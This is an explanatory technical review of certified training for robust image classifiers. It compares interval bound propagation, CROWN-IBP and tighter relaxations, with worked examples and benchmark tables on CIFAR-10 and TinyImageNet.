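# Certified accuracy from certified training, 2018 to 2026: is the gap to standard training closing?

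## What is certified accuracy, and which gap is being measured?

Certified training methods produce neural networks with a mathematical proof that they resist small changes to their inputs. These networks classify ordinary images less accurately than networks trained for accuracy alone. Since 2018, researchers have tracked this gap mainly on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and downscaled versions of ImageNet. Whether the gap is shrinking depends partly on which accuracies are compared.

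### Adversarial examples and the radius ε

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a barely perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it, and that the same change could also mislead a second network trained on a different part of the data.

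Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that tiny changes to an input can have a large effect because they add up. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If an attacker moves each of n inputs by ε in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum grows by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so n is 3,072. With ε at 2/255, the sum for a neuron that takes the whole image as input grows by about 24m, as much as if 24 of those values had changed from zero to full brightness.

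The letter ε stands for the perturbation radius, the most that any pixel value may change on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary digital images store each value in 8 bits, which gives 256 levels spaced 1/255 apart. A radius of 2/255 therefore allows a shift of two levels, under 1% of the range, and 8/255 allows eight levels, about 3%. A person can still recognize what the picture shows after either change. Even a one-level shift can change an image classifier's output, as Goodfellow and colleagues showed with GoogLeNet.

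The L-infinity norm measures a change to an image by its largest single entry, and all the images within ε of a given image form its L-infinity ball. For a CIFAR-10 image, this ball is a box with 3,072 dimensions. At ε = 2/255, each value can take up to five levels (two down, two up, or unchanged), so one image can have about 10^2147 digital neighbours. That is too many to test one by one, and a certificate must also cover the points between the levels. It does not cover anything outside the box. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, cautions that high certified accuracy at a fixed radius does not generally guarantee robustness to other kinds of change.

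### Three accuracies

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Empirical robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attacks tried, usually AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier, a program that analyses the network's weights, proves that the network classifies every point in the ball correctly.

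For a given network and set of images, certified accuracy cannot exceed empirical robust accuracy or clean accuracy, because a proof for the whole ball covers the unaltered image at the centre and every point an attack might reach. But an image that counts towards the other two measures is not always certified, since the attack may have missed a change that makes the network misclassify it.

In *CTBENCH*, a benchmark study by Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), for example, a network trained with a method called MTL-IBP classified 78.82% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly. At a radius of 2/255, 67.69% of the images withstood attack and the verifier certified 64.41%. That leaves 328 images that withstood attack but that the verifier could not certify, so it is unknown whether the network is robust on them.

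The ordering need not hold across different networks. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Mao and colleagues certified 93.95% of images for one network at a radius of 0.3, while an ordinary adversarially trained network classified 93.83% correctly under attack.

### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of robust training as a minimum over a maximum:

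min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and δ for the change to the image. L is the loss, a number that is small when the network gives the correct class a clearly higher score than the others, and E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the loss under the most damaging change to each image, and the outer minimum is taken over the weights to make the average of that loss as small as possible.

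Computing the inner maximum exactly is impractical for networks of useful size, so training methods approximate it from below or above. An attack approximates it from below, because the true maximum is at least as high as any loss the attack reaches. The most common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a random point in the ball. It then repeatedly moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss and clips the result back into the ball. Adversarial training runs such an attack on each training image and updates the weights using the attacked image instead of the original.

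Mądry and colleagues tested how close PGD comes to the maximum loss by restarting it 100,000 times on each of several images. They found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that gradient-based attacks rarely miss a much higher loss, but they acknowledged that isolated, higher maxima might still exist.

A relaxation approaches from above. It replaces the set of outputs that the network can actually produce over the ball with a larger, simpler set that contains it, and takes the worst point of the larger set. The loss there is at least as high as the true maximum:

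loss under attack ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss from a relaxation

With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, any misclassified input has a loss of at least log 2, about 0.69. If the upper bound on the right-hand side is below that value for an image, no change within ε can make the network misclassify it. A low loss under attack does not prove this. Certified training includes such an upper bound in the training objective, either alone or together with an attack.

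### Verifiers, and why exact proofs are hard

After training, a verifier works with margins, each of which is the correct class's score minus a rival class's score. The network is robust on an image if its margin over every rival is positive at every point of the ball.

An incomplete verifier uses a relaxation to compute a lower bound on the smallest margin. A positive bound is a certificate, but a negative one is inconclusive because the network may be vulnerable or the bound may be loose. Interval bound propagation, the incomplete verifier that needs the least computation, passes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron through the network.

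Given enough time, a complete verifier settles every case. The difficulty is the ReLU, the function that most of these networks apply after each layer. A ReLU leaves a positive value unchanged (its active phase) and turns a negative value into zero (its inactive phase). Without such functions the task would be easy, because *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) reduces the purely linear case to linear programming, which standard software solves efficiently. With n ReLUs, each in one of two phases, a naive method may have to solve 2^n linear problems, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues pointed out in *Reluplex* (2017).

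Branch and bound is the usual way to avoid most of them. The verifier first computes a bound for the whole ball that is quick to compute, and stops if the bound is positive. Otherwise it picks a ReLU whose phase is not yet fixed and splits the problem in two, one part for each phase. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes the splits in Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, in the same terms. Each part has one fewer non-linearity, so its bound is usually tighter. The verifier discards the parts it can prove safe, splits the rest again, and stops early if it finds a real counterexample.

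No known refinement lets a verifier decide every case quickly. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete by a reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses with three terms each. They built a network with one input for each variable and a small group of neurons for each clause, which outputs 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it does not. The final neuron adds these outputs, so it can reach the number of clauses only if some assignment satisfies them all. A verifier that could quickly decide whether this is possible would also solve 3-SAT quickly, which no known algorithm does in every case. The NP-complete task here is deciding whether a counterexample exists. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that proving none exists is co-NP-complete.

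This result concerns the hardest instances, and many real ones are easier. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, and found that their solver could often ignore many of the ReLUs. Verifiers have improved a good deal since, but Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) observe in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that verifiers often still cannot solve hard cases with a reasonable amount of computation.

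Certified accuracy therefore depends on the network, the verifier and the time limit. For the MTL-IBP network described above, interval bounds alone certified 0.62% of the images, a tighter incomplete verifier certified 23.31%, and a complete verifier certified 64.41%.

Adversarially trained networks do far worse under verification. Mao and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 that correctly classified 72.41% of the test images under attack. They gave a complete verifier 1,000 seconds for each of the first ten images, and it certified none. The same happened with every adversarially trained network in their benchmark, and they recorded the certified accuracy of each as approximately zero. Checking the whole test set was impractical, because one machine would need about 84 days if each image that survived attack used its full 1,000 seconds.

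De Palma tested 500 images rather than ten, allowing up to 600 seconds for each. His adversarially trained networks reached 1.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.0% at 8/255. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset, certified accuracy was 17.4% at 1/255. "Approximately zero" is therefore a fair description of the CIFAR-10 results, but it does not hold for all adversarially trained networks.

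Most of the images left uncertified in this way may well be robust. Adversarial training lowers the loss at the points tried during the attack, but it does nothing to keep a relaxation tight or to fix the phases of the ReLUs, and a verifier must split on the ReLUs whose phases are not fixed. Mao and colleagues estimated that, on MNIST at a radius of 0.1, a network trained with interval bounds had about a third as many ReLUs changing phase within the ball as one trained with a strong form of adversarial training.

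### The benchmarks and the three gaps

CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and lorries. Researchers usually test on it at radii of 2/255 and 8/255. Most of these methods require too much computation for full-resolution ImageNet, so researchers use two reduced versions instead, both at 64 by 64 pixels. TinyImageNet has 200 classes, ImageNet64 keeps all 1,000, and the usual radius for both is 1/255.

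Most of the comparisons use the same network, CNN7. It has seven convolutional and linear layers and, in the version Mao and colleagues used, more than 10 million parameters. With standard training, which aims only for clean accuracy, it reaches 91.27% on CIFAR-10 and 47.96% on TinyImageNet. Other architectures score higher on both, but using CNN7 as the baseline separates the effect of certified training from that of a better architecture.

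Three differences, all in percentage points, measure what certification costs:

- The accuracy cost is the clean accuracy of standard training minus the clean accuracy of the certified network. It is what a user loses on unaltered images.
- The certified shortfall is the clean accuracy of standard training minus certified accuracy. It compares what a network can do without guarantees with what another can guarantee.
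- The provability gap is the best empirical robust accuracy minus certified accuracy. The best figure may come from a different network, usually an adversarially trained one.

The table gives them for the MTL-IBP networks of Mao and colleagues. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports the best empirical figure for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The best empirical figure at 8/255 comes from Mao and colleagues, and the one for TinyImageNet comes from De Palma. All of these figures are for CNN7 networks.

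| | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, standard training (%) | 91.27 | 91.27 | 47.96 |
| Clean accuracy, certified network (%) | 78.82 | 54.28 | 35.97 |
| Certified accuracy (%) | 64.41 | 35.41 | 27.73 |
| Best empirical robust accuracy (%) | 73.62 | 42.48 | 34.17 |
| Accuracy cost (points) | 12.45 | 36.99 | 11.99 |
| Certified shortfall (points) | 26.86 | 55.86 | 20.23 |
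| Provability gap (points) | 9.21 | 7.07 | 6.44 |

The gaps can move independently. A new attack-based training method widens the provability gap even if certified networks stay the same, and a stronger verifier narrows both the provability gap and the certified shortfall but leaves the accuracy cost unchanged. Part of the accuracy cost comes from training for robustness rather than from requiring proof. At 8/255, the best adversarially trained network of Mao and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 78.95%, some 12 points below standard training, and almost no certified accuracy.

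## How does interval bound propagation train a certifiable network?

Interval bound propagation (IBP) produces some of the loosest bounds of any incomplete verifier. Today's best certified training methods still use these bounds, as Kaulen and colleagues note. When IBP set its first records in October 2018, the leading methods used tighter bounds that took far more computation.

### The tighter bounds that came first

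Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, started from the ReLU. Suppose its input lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit u. Over that range the graph of its output is a bent line, which Wong and Kolter replaced with the triangle between it and the straight line that joins its two ends:

output ≥ 0, output ≥ input, output ≤ u × (input − l) / (u − l)

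If l and u have the same sign, the ReLU's phase is fixed and the description is exact. With triangles in place of the ReLUs, finding the smallest margin becomes a linear program. Solving one for every image and rival class would take too long during training, so Wong and Kolter used the dual, a companion problem in which every feasible solution gives a valid lower bound on the margin. They chose one such solution in advance and showed that a single backward pass through a slightly modified network computes its bound. The bound is the margin of a linearized network at the unaltered image, minus ε times the summed sensitivity to every pixel value, minus a penalty for each ReLU whose phase is not fixed.

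Most of the computation goes into finding l and u for every neuron. This takes one pass through the network for each input dimension (3,072 on CIFAR-10) and another for each ReLU whose phase is not fixed. A small convolutional network for MNIST took about five hours to train, which Wong and Kolter say is two to three orders of magnitude longer than ordinary training. The method certified 94.18% of the test images at a radius of 0.1, and the only other guarantee they knew of at that radius was 65%.

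Six months later, *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method whose computation grows linearly with the size of the network. The terms in the bound that are slow to compute are sums of absolute values. Instead of computing them exactly during training, Wong and colleagues passed a few dozen random vectors through the network and estimated each sum from the median of the results. This made training on CIFAR-10 feasible, although one epoch (a pass through the training data) still took 28 minutes for their largest network. That network certified 53.89% of images at 2/255 and 21.78% at 8/255.

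At the larger radius its clean accuracy was only 28.67%. Wong and colleagues observed that the bound penalizes the weights, often so strongly that many filters become zero and much of the network goes unused. Larger networks did not reliably do better. At 8/255, a network with 62,464 hidden neurons certified 16.57% of images, while one with a tenth as many certified 20.75%.

They also reported 63.59% at 2/255 for a cascade, in which each network handles the images that earlier ones could not certify. This figure is not comparable with those for single networks, because a certificate from the first network covers only that network's answers. If an attacker alters the image so that the first network can no longer certify it, the altered image passes to another network, which may answer differently.

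Mirman, Gehr and Vechev introduced the other main approach of 2018, DiffAI, in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*. Abstract interpretation analyses a program by running it on whole sets of inputs at once. The simplest set is a box, with one interval per neuron. A hybrid zonotope writes each neuron as a centre plus multiples of error terms that it shares with other neurons. This is more precise because it records which neurons rise and fall together. *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019) gives an example in which a box includes outputs that a hybrid zonotope excludes. But each error term is one more vector that every layer has to process, so here too more precision requires more computation.

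### The interval rules

Wong and Kolter had found that simpler bounds, which pass from layer to layer, were looser than theirs by many orders of magnitude. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) nevertheless returned to interval bounds in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They acknowledged that others had already tried training with these bounds and that a naive version is unstable. They added a different loss, a tighter treatment of the last layer and a training curriculum.

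The computation begins with an interval from x − ε to x + ε for every pixel value. An affine layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W and adds a constant b. To pass intervals through it, IBP describes each one by its centre and its radius, which is half its width:

new centre = W × centre + b

new radius = |W| × radius

Here |W| is the matrix W with all minus signs removed, so the contributions to the radius add up without cancelling, just as small pixel changes add up in an adversarial example. For a single neuron whose inputs vary independently, the interval is exact.

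The rule for the ReLU is simpler. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so IBP applies it to both limits, turning an interval from l to u into one from max(0, l) to max(0, u). The same works for any increasing activation function.

Propagating the bounds takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. On a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds per epoch for standard training, 3.5 seconds for IBP, 8.5 seconds for adversarial training with seven attack steps, and two minutes for the method of Wong and colleagues. IBP's speed let them train much larger networks, including one on ImageNet64.

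### A worked example

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes, of which A is correct:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

score A = 2h₁ − h₂, score B = h₁ + h₂

The unaltered input is (0.5, 0.4), which gives A a score of 1.7 and B a score of 1.0. With ε at 0.1, the interval rules give:

| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
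| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 to 1.1 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.3 |
| h₁ | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 to 1.1 |
| h₂ | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 to 0.3 |
| Score A | 1.65 | 0.55 | 1.1 to 2.2 |
| Score B | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.7 to 1.4 |

The lowest possible score for A is 1.1 and the highest for B is 1.4, so the lower bound on the margin is −0.3, which is too low to certify the input. The bound is loose partly because both scores depend on the same hidden neurons, and subtracting their separate bounds ignores this. Gowal and colleagues avoid the problem by merging the last layer with the margin calculation. Subtracting the two formulas first gives a margin of h₁ − 2h₂, whose lowest value over the intervals is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. This is positive, so the network is certifiably robust on this input.

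The true smallest margin is 0.3, at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3. The interval bound is still too low because it combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂. No input produces both, since h₁ falls to 0.7 only when x₁ is 0.4, and h₂ rises to 0.3 only when x₁ is 0.6. Wong and Kolter's bound, which traces both neurons back to the same inputs, equals the true margin of 0.3. At a radius of 0.15, the true smallest margin is 0.1, so the network is robust, but the interval bound is −0.2, so IBP cannot certify it.

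### From bounds to a loss

Gowal and colleagues turn the bounds into a training loss by constructing worst-case logits (raw class scores), giving the correct class the lowest score the bounds allow and every other class the highest. A single input may not produce all these scores at once, but the cross-entropy loss on them is at least as high as the loss under any change to the input within ε. Since cross-entropy depends only on differences between scores, the merged margins can replace the separate scores.

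In the example, the loss on the unaltered input is 0.40 and the true worst-case loss is 0.55. Bounding the scores separately gives an upper bound of 0.85 on the worst-case loss, and using the merged margin reduces that bound to 0.64. This is below log 2, or 0.69, as it must be for a certified input.

The full training loss combines the ordinary loss with the worst-case one:

L = κ × loss on the unaltered image + (1 − κ) × loss on the worst-case logits

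The weight κ lies between 0 and 1. With κ at 1 this is standard training, and lower values give more weight to certification.

Gowal and colleagues tested merging and cross-entropy on MNIST at a radius of 0.4, taking the median of ten training runs. For their smallest network, using both raised certified accuracy by 5.15 points over using neither. For the largest, the gain was 1.99 points, and merging alone accounted for only 0.29. They took this as a sign that larger networks can adapt to a weaker bound.

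### Why the radius has to start at zero

In an untrained network, intervals widen rapidly from layer to layer. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) describes the bounds as exploding at initialization. As a rough example, suppose each neuron in a convolutional layer reads 576 values (3 by 3 positions in 64 channels), and the random starting weights have variance 1/576. The weights then have an average size of about 0.033, so the |W| rule multiplies an interval's width by about 19. The ReLU halves the width on average, so intervals grow nearly tenfold per layer, or roughly 80,000-fold over five layers.

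With bounds that wide, the worst-case loss is huge for every image, whatever the network has learned. Training can reduce it by shrinking the weights until the network produces almost the same output for every image. The MNIST experiments fit this account. Without a gradual increase in ε, none of the networks exceeded 11.35% accuracy, which is what a network would score by predicting "one" for every image, since 1,135 of the 10,000 test images show that digit.

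The curriculum avoids this by starting with ε at 0 and κ at 1, so the network first learns to classify unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, this phase lasted 5,000 steps. Over the next 50,000 steps, ε rose steadily to its full value, so the intervals at each stage were only slightly wider than those the weights had already adjusted to. Over the same steps, κ fell to either 0.5 or 0, and Gowal and colleagues kept whichever final value worked better. They set the final ε 10% above the test radius because they found that training at a larger radius can help a network generalize.

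The CIFAR-10 schedule took 3,200 epochs in large batches on 32 of Google's tensor processing units, so the full run required a lot of compute even though a single IBP step requires little.

### The results on CIFAR-10

For the main comparison, Gowal and colleagues trained networks of three sizes, the largest with 17 million parameters, and tested them on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Networks trained with one verifier's bounds often do well only under that verifier, so they used a complete verifier for every method. This verifier expresses each verification problem as a mixed-integer program (MIP), a linear program with added on-off variables for whether ReLUs are active. If the solver had no answer after 10 minutes, they tried a linear relaxation, and if that also failed to verify the image, they counted it as vulnerable.

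The table shows Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues' best networks from the conference version of their paper, *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (2019). The paper reports error rates, converted here to accuracies. A dash marks a figure that is missing or that the verifier could not establish in time.

| Training method | Radius | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD attack (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
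|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2/255 | 83.34 | 12.76 | – |
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 84.46 | 57.99 | – |
| Wong and colleagues, published | 2/255 | 68.28 | – | 53.89 |
| Wong and colleagues, retrained | 2/255 | 63.99 | 54.89 | 50.04 |
| IBP | 2/255 | 70.16 | 54.91 | 50.02 |
| Standard | 8/255 | 83.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 79.67 | 24.05 | – |
| Wong and colleagues, published | 8/255 | 28.67 | – | 21.78 |
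| Wong and colleagues, retrained | 8/255 | 28.97 | 21.86 | 20.79 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 49.49 | 34.77 | 32.04 |

At 8/255, verified error (100% minus certified accuracy) fell from Wong and colleagues' 78.22% to 67.96%. Clean accuracy also rose by more than 20 points, so the gain in certified accuracy did not come from lowering clean accuracy.

IBP's advance over all earlier methods was smaller than those 10 points. The same table in the paper lists a certified accuracy of 26.67%, at a slightly smaller radius of 7.65/255, for an earlier method by Dvijotham and colleagues that trains a second network to help compute the bounds. Nearly four points of IBP's final figure also depended on a much longer training run, since IBP certified 28.30% when trained for 350 epochs in small batches.

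At a radius of 2/255, IBP had a verified error of 49.98%, worse than the 46.11% that Wong and colleagues had published. They had verified their network with their own incomplete bound, so a complete verifier could only have widened their lead. When Gowal and colleagues retrained Wong's method on their own networks, its verified error was 49.96%, almost the same as IBP's. They remarked that Wong's method generally works better at small radii. A likely reason is that few ReLUs change phase within a small ball, which makes the triangle relaxation in Wong's method nearly exact, whereas interval bounds ignore the dependence between neurons even when every phase is fixed.

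The adversarial training baseline at 8/255 is weak. In the table, IBP has higher accuracy under attack than this baseline, 34.77% to 24.05%, but Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that Mądry and colleagues had reached 47.04% with a larger network and a milder attack.

Compared with the standard network in the same experiment, IBP lost 13.18 points of accuracy at 2/255 and 33.85 points at 8/255. Its certified accuracy was 33.32 and 51.30 points below the standard network's accuracy. Failed proofs account for little of this shortfall. At 8/255, only 2.73% of the images withstood attack without being certified, so even a perfect verifier could have added at most 2.73 points. The rest of the shortfall comes from images that the network misclassifies, either unaltered or under attack.

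### How a loose bound becomes tight

Gowal and colleagues evaluated the same trained networks with interval bounds alone and with the exact solver. At 8/255, the verified error was 68.44% with intervals and 67.96% with the solver, a difference of 48 images in 10,000. Interval bounds are generally loose, but they were almost as good as an exact method on a network trained to keep them tight. The gap was larger at 2/255, where the verified error was 55.88% with intervals and 49.98% with the solver, so intervals missed 590 images that the solver could certify.

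The network adapts because the training loss penalizes a wide interval in the same way as real vulnerability, so gradient descent favours weights for which the interval bounds nearly match the true range of outputs. Gowal and colleagues observed this in a small network with two inputs, where the interval box was far larger than the true set of outputs at the start and had tightened around it after 800 training steps.

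The worked example shows one way weights can achieve this. Suppose the hidden neurons were h₁ = ReLU(x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁), and the margin were 3h₁ − h₂. Wherever x₁ is at least as large as x₂, this equals the margin of the original network. Each hidden neuron now depends on a different input, so interval arithmetic loses nothing by treating them as independent, and the bound at ε = 0.1 is 3 × 0.3 − 0.6 = 0.3, the exact value. At ε = 0.15 the bound is 0.1, also exact, so IBP can certify this network even though it could not certify the original.

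The replacement is also a simpler function, since it no longer changes slope where x₁ and x₂ are equal. Real networks seem to become simpler in a similar way. Most weights in the first-layer filters of Gowal and colleagues' IBP networks were near zero, making the filters far sparser than those from standard training. They concluded that IBP strongly limits what a network of a given size can represent (there are theoretical limits too), so larger networks are often preferable. But larger networks also make the intervals more likely to explode early in training, and they suggested that tighter bounds, which are slower to compute, might help then.

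## Do tighter bounds than intervals give better networks?

Interval bounds are loosest at the start of training, before the network has adapted to them. Eight months after the first IBP results, *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced CROWN-IBP, which uses a tighter bound early in training. It improved on IBP at both of the usual CIFAR-10 radii. But when researchers kept tight bounds throughout training at 8/255, they usually got worse networks than with intervals. By 2021, plain IBP with better training had also outperformed the original CROWN-IBP at that radius.

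### From intervals to lines

CROWN-IBP begins with an ordinary IBP pass, which gives every neuron a lower limit l and an upper limit u. It then encloses every ReLU whose phase is not fixed between two straight lines:

α × input ≤ output ≤ u × (input − l) / (u − l)

The upper line is the same as Wong and Kolter's. The slope α of the lower line is 1 if u is larger than −l and 0 otherwise, because that choice leaves less area between the lines. This rule comes from CROWN, an earlier verifier.

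In the two-neuron network from the previous section, at a radius of 0.15, the input to the second ReLU, x₁ − x₂, runs from −0.2 to 0.4. IBP allows any output from 0 to 0.4, whatever the input. The lines are output ≤ ⅔ × (input + 0.2) and output ≥ input, so when the input is 0.1 they allow only outputs from 0.1 to 0.2. The area between them is 0.06, a quarter of the area of IBP's rectangle. But the lines are not tighter everywhere. At an input of −0.2, the lower line allows an output of −0.2, which no ReLU can produce.

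Next comes a backward pass, which starts from the margin, here h₁ − 2h₂. It replaces each ReLU with its lower line if the ReLU's weight is positive and with its upper line if the weight is negative, so the result can never exceed the true margin. The first ReLU is always active in this example, so h₁ is simply x₁ + x₂. The second has a negative weight and gets its upper line:

margin ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 2 × ⅔ × (x₁ − x₂ + 0.2) ≈ −0.33x₁ + 2.33x₂ − 0.27

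The lowest value of this expression in the ball is 0.1, at x₁ = 0.65 and x₂ = 0.25. That is the true smallest margin, whereas IBP's bound was −0.2. The linear bound is tighter because x₁ and x₂ stay in the formula until the end. In a deeper network, the pass repeats the replacement layer by layer until only pixel values remain.

The training loss uses a weighted average of the two bounds:

margin bound = β × linear bound + (1 − β) × interval bound

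Both are valid lower bounds on the margin, so their average is too. Zhang and colleagues start with β at 1 and reduce it to 0 while ε grows to its full value, after which training is plain IBP. When they compared the two bounds during training, the linear one was much tighter early on, but the difference had almost vanished when ε reached its full value.

Zhang and colleagues return to intervals because training on linear bounds alone seems to restrict the network too much at large radii. In one MNIST experiment, they raised the radius ε from 0 to 0.3 and tracked the size of one layer's weights. With Wong and colleagues' method, the weights did not grow, and at a radius of about 0.2 they began to shrink while the verified error rose. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing and the verified error rose little. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, where linear bounds had worked well before, Zhang and colleagues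 left β at 1 throughout.

### Cost, and how loss fusion reduces it

CROWN runs a backward pass for every hidden neuron to find its limits l and u. CROWN-IBP takes these limits from the interval pass and works backwards only from the output, so the backward pass needs about as much computation as one forward pass per class. On one medium-sized CIFAR-10 network, training on a single GPU took 23 minutes with IBP, 69 minutes with CROWN-IBP and 14 hours with the method of Wong and colleagues.

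Ten classes are manageable, but the 1,000 classes of ImageNet64 are not. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, removed this dependence with a technique called loss fusion. The cross-entropy loss is the logarithm of a single sum:

S = sum over all classes of exp(−margin over that class)

The correct class has a margin of 0 over itself, so it contributes 1 to S. Xu and colleagues treat S as the network's last layer and run the backward pass from that one number, instead of bounding every margin and then computing the loss. This way, the amount of computation no longer grows with the number of classes. They also proved that, given the same limits on the margins, their bound on the loss is at least as tight as the one from separate margins.

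On CIFAR-10, an epoch of a seven-layer network took 12 seconds with standard training, 22 with IBP, 56 with linear bounds and 33 with linear bounds and loss fusion. On TinyImageNet, training with linear bounds ran out of memory without loss fusion, while training with both took 2.9 times as long as standard training.

### CROWN-IBP against IBP on CIFAR-10

Zhang and colleagues used the largest network of Gowal and colleagues, which has five convolutional and two linear layers, and a similar schedule of 3,200 epochs. The first 320 epochs were standard training, and ε rose over the next 1,600. They trained each method with three settings of κ, the weight on the ordinary loss. For each method, the table shows the network with the highest certified accuracy, with error rates converted to accuracies. They verified each network with the bound used at the end of its training, which was linear for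 CROWN-IBP at 2/255 and interval for the rest.

| Training method | Radius | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD attack (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2/255 | 60.78 | 49.60 | 44.81 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2/255 | 71.52 | 59.72 | 53.97 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 41.57 | 31.27 | 29.19 |
| CROWN-IBP | 8/255 | 45.98 | 34.58 | 33.06 |

CROWN-IBP beats IBP on every measure, but its 9-point lead in certified accuracy at 2/255 is partly due to the verifier. Gowal and colleagues had used an exact solver to certify 50.02% for their own IBP network, which would reduce the lead to about 4 points, although an exact solver might also raise CROWN-IBP's result. CROWN-IBP beat the 53.89% of Wong and colleagues by only 8 images in 10,000, with clean accuracy about 3 points higher. Tuning also matters, since later work raised plain IBP to 55.99% on CNN7.

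At 8/255, the lead is 3.87 points over the retrained IBP network but only about 1 point over the published IBP result of 32.04%. Zhang and colleagues learned from Gowal and colleagues that the published result required an additional adversarial training loss. Without that loss, IBP certified 26.48% with interval bounds and 27.09% with a solver. Xu and colleagues also describe the published result as hard to reproduce.

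CROWN-IBP also offered a better trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues varied κ, networks with about 30% certified accuracy reached roughly 55% clean accuracy with CROWN-IBP, against 45% with IBP.

Much of the benefit at 8/255 may come from avoiding failed runs. Zhang and colleagues trained eight medium-sized architectures with a final κ of 0.5. The median certified accuracy was similar, at 24.41% for IBP and 25.31% for CROWN-IBP, but the worst IBP network certified 2.07% of the images, compared with 23.34% for the worst CROWN-IBP network.

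### The paradox of certified training

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) compared intervals with four tighter relaxations, using a single bound throughout each training run. The four were hBox, DeepZ, CROWN, and CROWN-IBP with β fixed at 1. The hBox relaxation is a form of the hybrid zonotope that treats layers exactly until it reaches a ReLU whose phase is not fixed, where it uses an interval instead. DeepZ is equivalent to Wong and Kolter's bound.

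To measure tightness, they certified a normally trained MNIST network with each relaxation at a range of radii and computed the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. The table lists the relaxations from loosest to tightest, with the certified accuracy that training with each one achieved. The networks are small and convolutional, and the dash marks a run that ran out of memory.

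| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous loss | Low sensitivity | MNIST, 0.3 (%) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP bound | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2 | – |

Intervals did best in five of the six combinations of dataset and network tested. The exception was a fully connected network on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, where the CROWN-IBP bound led 41.1% to 40.4%.

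The result for hBox is the most informative, because it did worse than intervals despite being provably tighter. On any given network, hBox certifies every image that intervals certify. This includes the best network IBP could find, so a perfect optimizer would do at least as well with hBox as with IBP. The shortfall must therefore come from the optimization. Jovanović and colleagues attribute it to two properties, continuity and sensitivity.

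CROWN's loss is discontinuous, meaning that a tiny change in the weights can make it jump. This happens because the slope of its lower line switches between 0 and 1. Take the function ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is a trainable weight. When w is 0 or slightly less, CROWN uses slope 0 and gets a lower bound of 1, which is exact. As soon as w rises above 0, it uses slope 1 and the bound drops to w. At w = 0.1, reducing w by 0.1 would raise the bound from 0.1 to 1, but the gradient points toward a larger w because the bound increases with w on that side of the jump. The interval bound stays at 1 on both sides.

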